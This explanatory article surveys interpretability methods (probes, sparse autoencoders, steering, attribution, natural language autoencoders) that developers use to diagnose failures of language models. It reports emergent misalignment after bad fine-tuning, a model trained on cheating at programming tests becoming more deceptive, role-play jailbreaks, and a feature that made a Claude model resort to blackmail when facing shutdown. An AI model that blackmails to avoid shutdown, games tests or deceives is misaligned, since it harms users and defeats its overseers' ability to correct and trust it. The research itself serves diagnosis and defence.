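# How AI developers use access to a model's internals to diagnose its failures

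## What developers can see inside a model, and what counts as a diagnosis

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one fragment at a time, by arithmetic on billions of numbers that no person wrote. The companies that train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can read and change those numbers, but someone using the finished chatbot cannot. A model may fail by hallucinating, which means producing a plausible statement that is false or has no basis in its training or in the text it was given. It may also flatter, deceive or ignore instructions. A company with access to the internals can collect these bad answers and also look for the point in the computation where they arose.

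Internal analysis, or white-box analysis, studies a model through those internal numbers. An outside test, or black-box test, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the two as complements. Outside tests are quick and broad, but they can only show that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one, and they don't show how the model reached an answer. Internal analysis tries to explain how, but it takes more computing and more of the researchers' time, and its explanations are often incomplete.

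### From a question to an answer

Take the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A good model continues it with "Austin".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers, its vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that Meta lets anyone download, the list has 4,096 entries. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it:

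vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because parts of the model change it only by adding to it, they can examine how much each part contributed. Much of the analysis of model internals uses this vector.

Attention moves information between positions. The model predicts the next word at the last token, "is", whose vector initially contains nothing about cities or states. An attention unit computes a weight for each earlier token from how well its vector matches the vector for "is", then brings over a weighted mix of information from those tokens. This is how information from "capital" and "Dallas" reaches "is".

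The feed-forward part contains thousands of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron multiplies the entries of the vector by its own set of numbers, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, which in one classic design turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation value at that token. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by this value and adds it to the running vector. Barez and colleagues describe feed-forward layers as a place where models often retrieve facts.

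After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

The multipliers in this account are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every question. The activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each text, such as the running vectors and the neurons' values. In Llama-3.1-8B, the running vector alone produces 131,072 unlabelled numbers for each token (4,096 entries at each of 32 layers). The model's answer doesn't show whether it used "Texas" as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin or had memorised the pairing.

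### Who can see which numbers

Users see only the text a model produces. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside specialists whom companies invite to test a model before release often can't see its internals either, and have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Grey-box" access falls between text-only and full access. A company might share the probabilities behind each token, for example, or a limited set of activations.

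An outside researcher can do much more with an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. The researcher can run the model on their own machines, record every activation and edit whatever looks interesting. Some developers also supply tools for studying their models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides them for every layer of the company's open Gemma 3 models, from the smallest (270 million weights) to the largest (27 billion). Making these tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, which few university groups could manage.

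Downloaded weights are only the end product of training. The developer also has the training data, snapshots of the model from earlier in training (checkpoints), and records of what happened at each stage. It can use these to investigate when a fault first appeared and which examples the model had just learned from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes this material separately as "outside-the-box" access and describes outsiders' access to it as highly limited. Definitions of white-box access vary. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include training data and configuration, so a researcher who has downloaded Llama has white-box access by Charnock's definition but lacks much of it by theirs.

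A few developers release nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI released its model's training data and all the intermediate checkpoints, as *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, and a Swiss team published the data, code and major checkpoints for *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The most widely used commercial models are not this open, so only their developers can investigate them at every level.

Even a developer can lose evidence, because activations exist only while the model runs and, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, companies rarely save them. To recompute them, a company needs the exact text and the exact version of the model that processed it.

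### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave the open model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a danger to the patient. They trained probes on the model's activations to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it scored a randomly chosen dangerous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Part of the probe's score may reflect differences in writing style. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that could only tell the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

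A probe needs somebody to decide in advance what to look for. Reading neurons one by one would avoid that, except that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that appear to stand for a concept, usually spread over many neurons. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

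activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a dictionary direction, each z is its strength on this token, and nearly every z is zero. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the active directions. Researchers then name a direction by looking at the texts on which it is active. Google DeepMind displays one from Gemma 3 that responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

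These names are guesses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that automatically written feature descriptions can score well even on random structure. According to Barez and colleagues, 10% to 50% of the features in a badly tuned SAE may never activate.

Steering changes an activation during a run by adding or subtracting a direction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers find a direction for refusal by averaging the activations over requests that a model refuses and subtracting the average over similar requests that it accepts. Adding this direction makes the model refuse more, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less.

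Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what depends on that component. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which was prompted to label factual statements deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, then by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features ranked in the top 100 on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing sets of the same size that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. When the team repeated the test over five resamplings, the gap narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%, though the order was the same each time.

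Developers have other tools for studying the same activations. Attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, model diffing compares the internals of two related models, and natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a readable sentence.

### Prediction, influence and mechanism

A company that says it has found "the cause" of a failure may mean that an internal signal predicts the failure, that changing the signal changes the failure, or that the signal is part of the process that ordinarily produces the failure. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one does not establish the next. Joshi and colleagues explain the differences using refusal. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, that shows only that refusal can be decoded there. If an intervention at that layer changes refusals, that shows the intervention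 works under the conditions tested. It does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new ways of getting around refusals.

A probe can predict a model's errors without identifying their cause, as an invented case shows. Suppose a company's assistant keeps giving false opening years for railway stations. Engineers ask it 1,000 questions, half about stations in big cities and half about rural ones. It gets 450 of the city questions right and 450 of the rural questions wrong. The engineers train a probe on the activations at the end of each question, and it predicts the errors with 90% accuracy. The probe has learned a direction that represents "rural place". When the engineers remove that direction and repeat the questions, the same 500 answers are wrong. Suppose the actual cause is that training rewarded the model for always naming a year, and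 a separate group of neurons supplies a plausible one whenever the model finds no stored date. This happens more often with rural stations because few texts mention them. The type of station affects both the direction and the errors, but the direction doesn't cause the errors. Among rural stations alone, the probe is useless because it predicts an error every time, including for the 50 questions the model gets right.

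In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3-8B's activations to predict whether the model would answer factual questions correctly. On one standard set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 88.8%, while a tiny text model given only the questions reached 82.6%. When the test questions came from subject areas absent from the probe's training, the probe fell to 70.3% and the text model to 57.6%. Llama's activations therefore do carry some information about whether its answer will be right, but much of the probe's 88.8% came from the topic of the question. Any developer announcing a hallucination probe ought to compare it with a predictor that uses only the questions.

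A better signal may still give little control over the model. In the medical study, Qwen's written answers identified only 65 of the 144 dangers. Basu and colleagues took the twenty SAE features most associated with danger and set them to the levels typical of the cases the model had caught, but this corrected none of the 79 misses. Their SAE may partly explain the failure, since it used about 1,455 features per token, while Barez and colleagues cite common settings of 32 to 150. Steering at high strength along the average difference between caught and missed cases worked better, correcting 19 misses but undoing 4 of the 65 correct detections.

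Failed steering also doesn't prove that a signal has no effect on the model's answers. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly on most attempts and gets wrong on others. A probe distinguished these errors from other kinds with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 ways of steering on 1,273 questions, and accuracy barely changed. But erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions did no harm. The most likely explanation is that the failure signal overlaps with computation the model needs to answer correctly, so changing one disrupts the other.

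Conversely, changing something inside a model can stop a behaviour without revealing its cause. Braking slows a car whatever made it go too fast, and a steering direction can suppress a behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, for example, removing the shared features in a run of 800 statements changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, but the answers became no more accurate. The features made the model more likely to answer "True", but at least part of what made it follow the instruction to deceive lay elsewhere.

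Barez and colleagues judge a claim about mechanism by whether the parts it identifies are necessary (removing them weakens the behaviour), sufficient (they reproduce it when the rest of the model runs on activations from a different input) and specific (other behaviours stay the same). A diagnosis should meet something like that standard on ordinary failing inputs, including some not used to find the parts, with random parts tested as a control. Few explanations fully meet it. Models often have several routes to the same output, so removing one may change nothing, and the circuits that researchers identify typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

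The Dallas question comes closer than most. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They found groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they instead suppressed Texas and switched on features for California, taken from a matching question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model does use the state as an intermediate step, although the team also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin. They chose this example because their method worked on it. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

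## Finding which internal features cause a bad output

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of the company's chatbot models, on bad advice about car maintenance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. When the researchers told the model they needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when a model learns one narrow kind of bad answer and then gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

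In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal features responsible for emergent misalignment. Their sparse autoencoder produced 2.1 million candidates. Testing a feature properly means changing it, generating new answers and grading them, which is impractical for that many features.

### Comparing a model before and after training

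The team narrowed the list by model diffing. They asked the original GPT-4o and nine fine-tuned versions 44 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Eight of the versions were fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice in different fields, and one on insecure code. For each feature, the team averaged the activation over the tokens of these conversations and subtracted the original model's average from each fine-tuned model's. They ranked the features by the average difference across the nine models and kept the top 1,000.

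A feature can become more active without affecting the answers, so the team tested each of the 1,000 features by steering the original GPT-4o with it at every token, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. A second model graded the answers and counted one as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. The team then tried the 40 features that produced the most misalignment at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and for each used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They ended with ten features, any of which made GPT-4o more misaligned when added and made the misaligned versions less misaligned when subtracted.

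The strongest of the ten features had ranked tenth by change in activation. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature because the web passages that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally dubious characters. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without limits. Its peak activation separated these role-playing jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 96%, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 93%. When the team added the feature to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic-book villain. Most of the other nine features responded to sarcasm or fiction, including one that responded to satirical bad advice.

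The team thinks GPT-4o learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones who would give bad advice. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens such a character, which brings out the rest of its behaviour too. In an experiment that directly supports this, steering the original model with the toxic persona feature made the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable and nearly all the sets of correct answers less probable. Training could therefore make the model fit the bad data better just by activating this feature.

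### What the toxic persona feature predicted and controlled

In the main comparison, the rise in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. It also gave early warning when the team mixed good and bad examples. The feature became more active with only 5% bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tests. This model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, yet the feature was more active than in a comparison model, and separate tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

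The toxic persona feature doesn't detect every kind of misalignment. It was barely active in some versions of GPT-4o that gave rambling, occasionally nasty answers after being fine-tuned on human-written data.

Wang and colleagues also had an easier job than most investigators. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that reliably triggered it, and were studying a short, narrow training run. To see how they would have done without the 44 questions, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features also made the top 100. Someone reading descriptions of 100 features could well have spotted them, but would still have needed questions that triggered the misbehaviour to test those features by steering.

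Researchers could predict misalignment from the toxic persona feature more fully than they could control it by changing the feature. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Adding it to GPT-4o led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. The toxic persona feature probably causes only part of the bad behaviour, with other features causing other parts.

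Ranking features by how much their activation increased also left out those whose activation fell, including the one that best corrected the misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. The one that fell furthest, which OpenAI called the "assistant persona" feature, is normally active at the marker that opens each of the chatbot's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with under 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the features that reduced misalignment when restored did little to cause it when suppressed in the original GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore describes them as protecting against misalignment, and the toxic persona feature as driving it.

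### Tracing the features to their training text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the diffing on four open-weight models with between 7 and 27 billion weights. They compared each badly fine-tuned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, which cancelled out features that rose merely because the training was about medicine or law. From the 200 features that rose or fell most, they picked roughly 30 per model whose descriptions sounded relevant. About a fifth of these produced misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. Random features from the same pool almost never did, so reading the descriptions helped. But the size of a feature's shift did not correlate with its power to steer the model, so the first stage of model diffing is a poor way to rank features, though it may be a reasonable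 way to filter them.

If fine-tuning only strengthens features that already exist, the features must come from the original training text. The developers of these four models don't publish that text, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web documents from an open training collection instead. They ranked the documents by how strongly each activated 23 of the misalignment features. The top-ranked documents were descriptions of villains from fan sites, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

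The team then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. Training on the raw documents pushed 21 of the 23 features in the expected direction, but misaligned behaviour was harder to produce. For three of the features, the team turned the human-written documents into answers to matching questions. In the most misaligned model trained on these, 4.6% of answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. The effect was clearer when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on these, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones less than 10% of the time. When the new text was based on random documents instead, 4.0% of answers were misaligned. The subject matter contributed, but so did either the question-and-answer format or some quality of machine-written text, and the team can't tell which from this experiment.

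None of this shows that the features came from those documents. A feature may respond strongly to fan-site villains even if it formed from other training data. A company with access to its model's training data could search that instead of a stand-in, but to prove where the features came from, it would have to train a model without the suspect documents.

### Attribution: finding suspects within one model

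Model diffing requires a version of the model without the failure for comparison, and it selects features that changed, whether or not they caused the bad output. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method OpenAI developed to avoid both problems. It selects suspect features using a single model and pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one good.

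The method starts from an ablation. Let a be the model's activation at one token of the prompt, and let d be a feature's direction, with length 1. The product a·d (multiply matching entries and add up) measures how far the activation points in that direction. Let ā be the average activation over a large set of prompts. Finally, let L be the loss on a particular answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A less likely answer has a higher loss. Replacing the feature's value with its average changes the loss by

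ΔL = L(with a·d replaced by ā·d) − L(unchanged)

If ΔL is positive, the answer became less likely without the feature, so the feature had been helping to produce it. But measuring ΔL takes a separate run of the model for every feature, and OpenAI typically uses about two million features.

Calculus provides a shortcut. The gradient g records how quickly the loss changes as each entry of a changes, and the model's software can compute all of g in one backward pass. The slope of the loss along the feature's direction is then g·d. A first-order Taylor expansion assumes that this slope stays the same all the way from the current value to the average, so that the change in loss is the slope times the distance:

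ΔL ≈ (g·d)(ā·d − a·d)

Taking out a minus sign gives the attribution score:

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

A feature scores high if it is more active than usual on the prompt and if increasing its activity would make the answer more likely. Scoring by the second condition alone would also pick out features that could have produced the answer but were inactive.

Suppose that for a bad answer g·d = −0.4, a·d = 3 and ā·d = 0.5. The feature is 2.5 above its average, so δ = 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. With natural logarithms, setting the feature to its average would cut the bad answer's probability to about 37% of its original value. For a good answer to the same prompt, the activations on the prompt are identical but the slope is different, say g·d = −0.1. Then δ = 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, and the good answer's probability would fall only to about 78% of its original value. The feature's score for this pair of answers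 is the difference between the two values of δ, 0.75. A feature that helps both answers equally, perhaps because it represents the topic, scores zero.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs. They recommend using answers that the model itself produced, since the aim is to explain what it did. Because the method scores features only on the prompt, it misses any that first become active during the answer.

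### Two case studies and one shared feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers and selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. Many of these features had directions closely aligned with words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". They then studied a second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs and again selecting the top 100 features.

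The researchers used steering to test the features listed by attribution and by model diffing. They subtracted each feature from the faulty model to see whether the model behaved better, and added it to a separate, well-behaved model to see whether that model behaved worse. In both studies, and for steering in either direction, the attribution list contained more features that changed behavior as expected than a model-diffing list of the same length, and its features had a larger average effect.

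The same feature ranked first on both attribution lists. Adding it to a well-behaved model also produced each fault more strongly than adding any other feature, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The web text that activated it most was emotionally charged political argument, and the answers it produced were aggressive and often violent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature and concluded that it causes both problems.

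That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The 53% and 40% come from adding the feature to a model that did not have the fault, so they measure what the feature can cause, which may not be what caused the original failures. A grader would presumably mark down almost any answer written in a violent, over-the-top style. The attribution scores are better evidence because they come from bad answers the faulty models gave, but they are estimates. A more direct check would be to hold the feature at its average value while the faulty model answers the original prompts again, do the same with random features, and compare how often the bad answers return. Subtracting the feature is a similar test, but it can push the feature far below its normal range.

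The method also requires suitable pairs, which can't always be found for ordinary failures. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led toward a correct answer. They found a suitable pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics, about 20% in coding and in following instructions, and 17% in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. They then applied a related attribution method to these pairs and got useful clues about some failures but not others.

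### When the approximation fails

Attribution assumes a constant slope, and models are full of curves. Suppose the loss depends on a feature's value x like this:

L(x) = 2 − 2/(1 + e^(−4(x − 1.5)))

The loss follows an S-shaped curve that drops from about 2 to about 0 as the feature's activation, x, passes 1.5. At x = 3 the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of about −0.02, so attribution predicts that moving the feature to its average of 0.5 would raise the loss by 0.05. The actual rise is 1.96. The feature causes almost the whole effect but gets a score near zero, because it is so strongly active that small changes in its activation barely change the loss.

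Zhang and Wang measured such errors on real models in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026). They worked mostly with attention units and neurons, and replaced each activation with its value from a slightly different input. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, attribution was off by 7% to 69% of the full range of effects for the five parts with the largest true effects. One attention unit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution, so a developer who tested only the top 20 by attribution would have missed it.

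Most of the error came from curvature in the rest of the network, after the part under study. Zhang and Wang correct for it by including the next term of the Taylor expansion. Applied to a feature, with s = (ā − a)·d for the distance moved and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the estimate becomes

ΔL ≈ (g·d)s + ½(dᵀHd)s²

In the S-shaped example, this raises the estimate only from 0.05 to 0.29. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the distance into several steps and recompute both terms at each. Five steps give 2.00, close to the true value of 1.96. Correcting every score would take too much computation, so they first flag the scores most likely to be wrong by comparing the size of the second term with the first. In a test on GPT-2, correcting only the flagged parts gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

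Attribution can also miss a part whose helpful and harmful effects cancel out, a problem that *AtP* (2024) identified in earlier work at Google DeepMind. The paper proposes switching off random parts of the backward pass so that the opposing effects cancel less completely. It also describes a way to check a ranking for missed parts, in which developers run the exact test on random groups of low-ranked parts and use the results to bound how large an overlooked effect could be.

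Exact ablation can also mislead when applied to SAE features, because training an SAE twice on the same model gives two somewhat different sets of features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined ten models and found in each a group of 38 to 106 features that almost never reappeared when the SAE was retrained. Together, these features reconstruct a single direction in the activations. They make up about 1% of the features in use, but their share of the total ablation effect is 2 to 66 times as large, and in the worst-affected models they rank highest. A developer should therefore check that a feature reappears in a second SAE trained on the same model before blaming it for a bad output.

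### What steering can't establish

OpenAI's researchers and Vetter and colleagues all used steering to confirm that the features they suspected caused the bad output. But a model may react to steering for reasons that have little to do with the feature. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding a random feature brought refusals close to zero on both harmful and harmless requests. Someone who had tried only that feature might have concluded that it controlled refusal. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of their models with 50 random features each, all from the pool that had shifted most in fine-tuning. At each feature's best strength, these gave on average 0.2% misaligned answers or fewer, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by description.

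Passing this control shows that a feature can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in the original failure. The strongest feature that Vetter and colleagues found, in Gemma 3, produced 62% misaligned answers in a well-behaved model, although fine-tuning on bad data had never produced more than 35%. Steering at that strength evidently did more than reproduce the effect of the training. In two of the four models, the feature that caused the most misalignment failed to remove it consistently from the fine-tuned versions, which suggests that those versions had become misaligned in another way.

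The results also depend on the choice of feature, steering strength and layer, which have no obvious right setting. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used Llama 3.1 8B to try to reproduce earlier feature-steering results from Anthropic. The basic method worked. A coffee feature was active on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and adding it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other features were more sensitive to strength. Adding a tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. A second coffee feature produced coffee at strength 5 and tea at strength 6, and by strength 8 the grammar was breaking down. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and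 in late layers it had little effect.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such problems are. They are still enough to show that a single successful demonstration is weak evidence, so a developer should report how the effect varies with strength and layer.

### When a feature's name is wrong

Ronge and colleagues also found a feature that another model had labelled "references to coffee" but that responded to the letters "coff". When they subtracted it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature's label mentioned climate change, but the feature was active on nearly 97% of all tokens. An engineer who read such labels in a list of suspected features could easily form a wrong theory of the failure.

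An accurate description of the text that activates a feature may still reveal little about how the feature affects the output. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of early results, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that looked alike by the usual measures. Both were active when a model read a question about the colour of grass and seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect on the answer because that feature represented green as a colour code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

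What distinguished the two was their connections to later features. The first led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second to features for writing colour codes. The same approach helped with a more serious case. Among several features related to desperation, the connections of only one suggested acting on desperation as opposed to discussing it. That was also the only one that could make Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, resort to blackmail in a test where it faced being shut down. (Anthropic also joins such connections into larger maps called attribution graphs, which it has used to study hallucination.)

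To test how much the connections help, the team made ten groups of similar-looking features, each containing one that affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have an effect, and scored its placement of the right feature on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. When the model saw only the texts that activated each feature, which are the usual evidence for naming it, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. With the best available evidence, which added the output words each feature favoured and its connections, it scored 0.355, still only moderately better than guessing. Ten groups is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to test a suspect feature's effect before relying on its name.

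A long conversation also has too many features to check by hand. With 64 active features per token, as in OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o, a 1,000-token answer yields 64,000 activations. Many concern grammar or word choice. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson tried averaging a model's activations over each turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages, which gives one short list of features per turn.

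In one test of this method, Qwen-2.5-7B was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95. An ordinary SAE mostly picked out features for digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature in the averaged version was related to wrong answers in number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. When another model had to identify a turn among ten using only the turn's features, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary features and 74% with the averaged ones. When asked which set described the whole turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time.

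## Translating activations into readable text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives an engineer a list of features, but someone still has to work out what each one means. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Like an SAE, an NLA tries to rebuild the activation from a simpler description, in this case text. An NLA can write anything, including false statements, while an SAE can describe an activation only with the features in its dictionary.

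### Three copies of one model

The method uses three copies of the model under investigation. The first, the target, stays frozen. It processes a text, and the researchers take its activation at one token and one layer. In most of their work on Claude, that layer is about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's vector with the target's activation. The verbalizer then writes an explanation without seeing the text that the target was processing.

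The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation. It has the model's layers up to the one under study, plus a final step that converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the target's activation.

For example, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbalizer's explanation kept mentioning a rabbit. The model then ended the couplet with "rabbit".

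Training tries to make the round trip from activation to text and back as accurate as possible. If h is the target's activation, z the verbalizer's explanation and AR(z) the reconstructor's estimate, the quantity to minimise is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The double bars mean the length of the difference between the two vectors, and the average runs over many activations and explanations. The team first scales every activation to length 1. It reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

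FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. If always guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.5, an NLA with an error of 0.15 would have an FVE of 0.7.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed a deep-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore starts with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.3 and 0.4.

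Reinforcement learning then improves the explanations. In the versions for open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from the way it wrote at the start. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new explanations by ordinary regression. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

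No part of this training checks whether an explanation is true. The team bases its case for believing the explanations on what happened when it used them.

### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one of these conversations, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" probably didn't trigger the switch, because the NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the investigators changed "vodka" to "champagne".

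The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then took five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, respectively, and counted the languages named in the explanations at each point. In every conversation, the explanations named the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

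A model might learn to look for a user's "real" language if someone had translated foreign-language prompts in its training data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. To predict such an answer, the model would have to infer the original language from faint clues in the English. The investigators searched the fine-tuning data for examples like this and found them.

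The training data is good evidence because it is independent of the NLA. The explanations led to a specific prediction about the data, and that prediction could easily have been wrong. To measure how much of the switching these examples caused, a developer would have to retrain the model without them and count the foreign-language replies again. It is also unclear how much the NLA contributed, since an engineer who saw Russian answers to English questions might have suspected mismatched training pairs anyway. But the explanations made that theory more likely than one about individual words such as "vodka", and the investigators learned from them what to search for.

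The champagne test used only the model's inputs and outputs. The other steps required the activations and training data of an unreleased version of Claude, and only the developer had both.

### Why a false explanation can score well

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successfully reconstructing an activation from an NLA's explanation shows only that the explanation contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, "the French capital, where Napoleon built the Eiffel Tower" is enough to identify Paris, although Napoleon died decades before the tower was built.

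An experiment from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, shows how large the gap can be. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from Claude's usual guesses about what the model was thinking, and the second started from guesses in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second reached 0.68.

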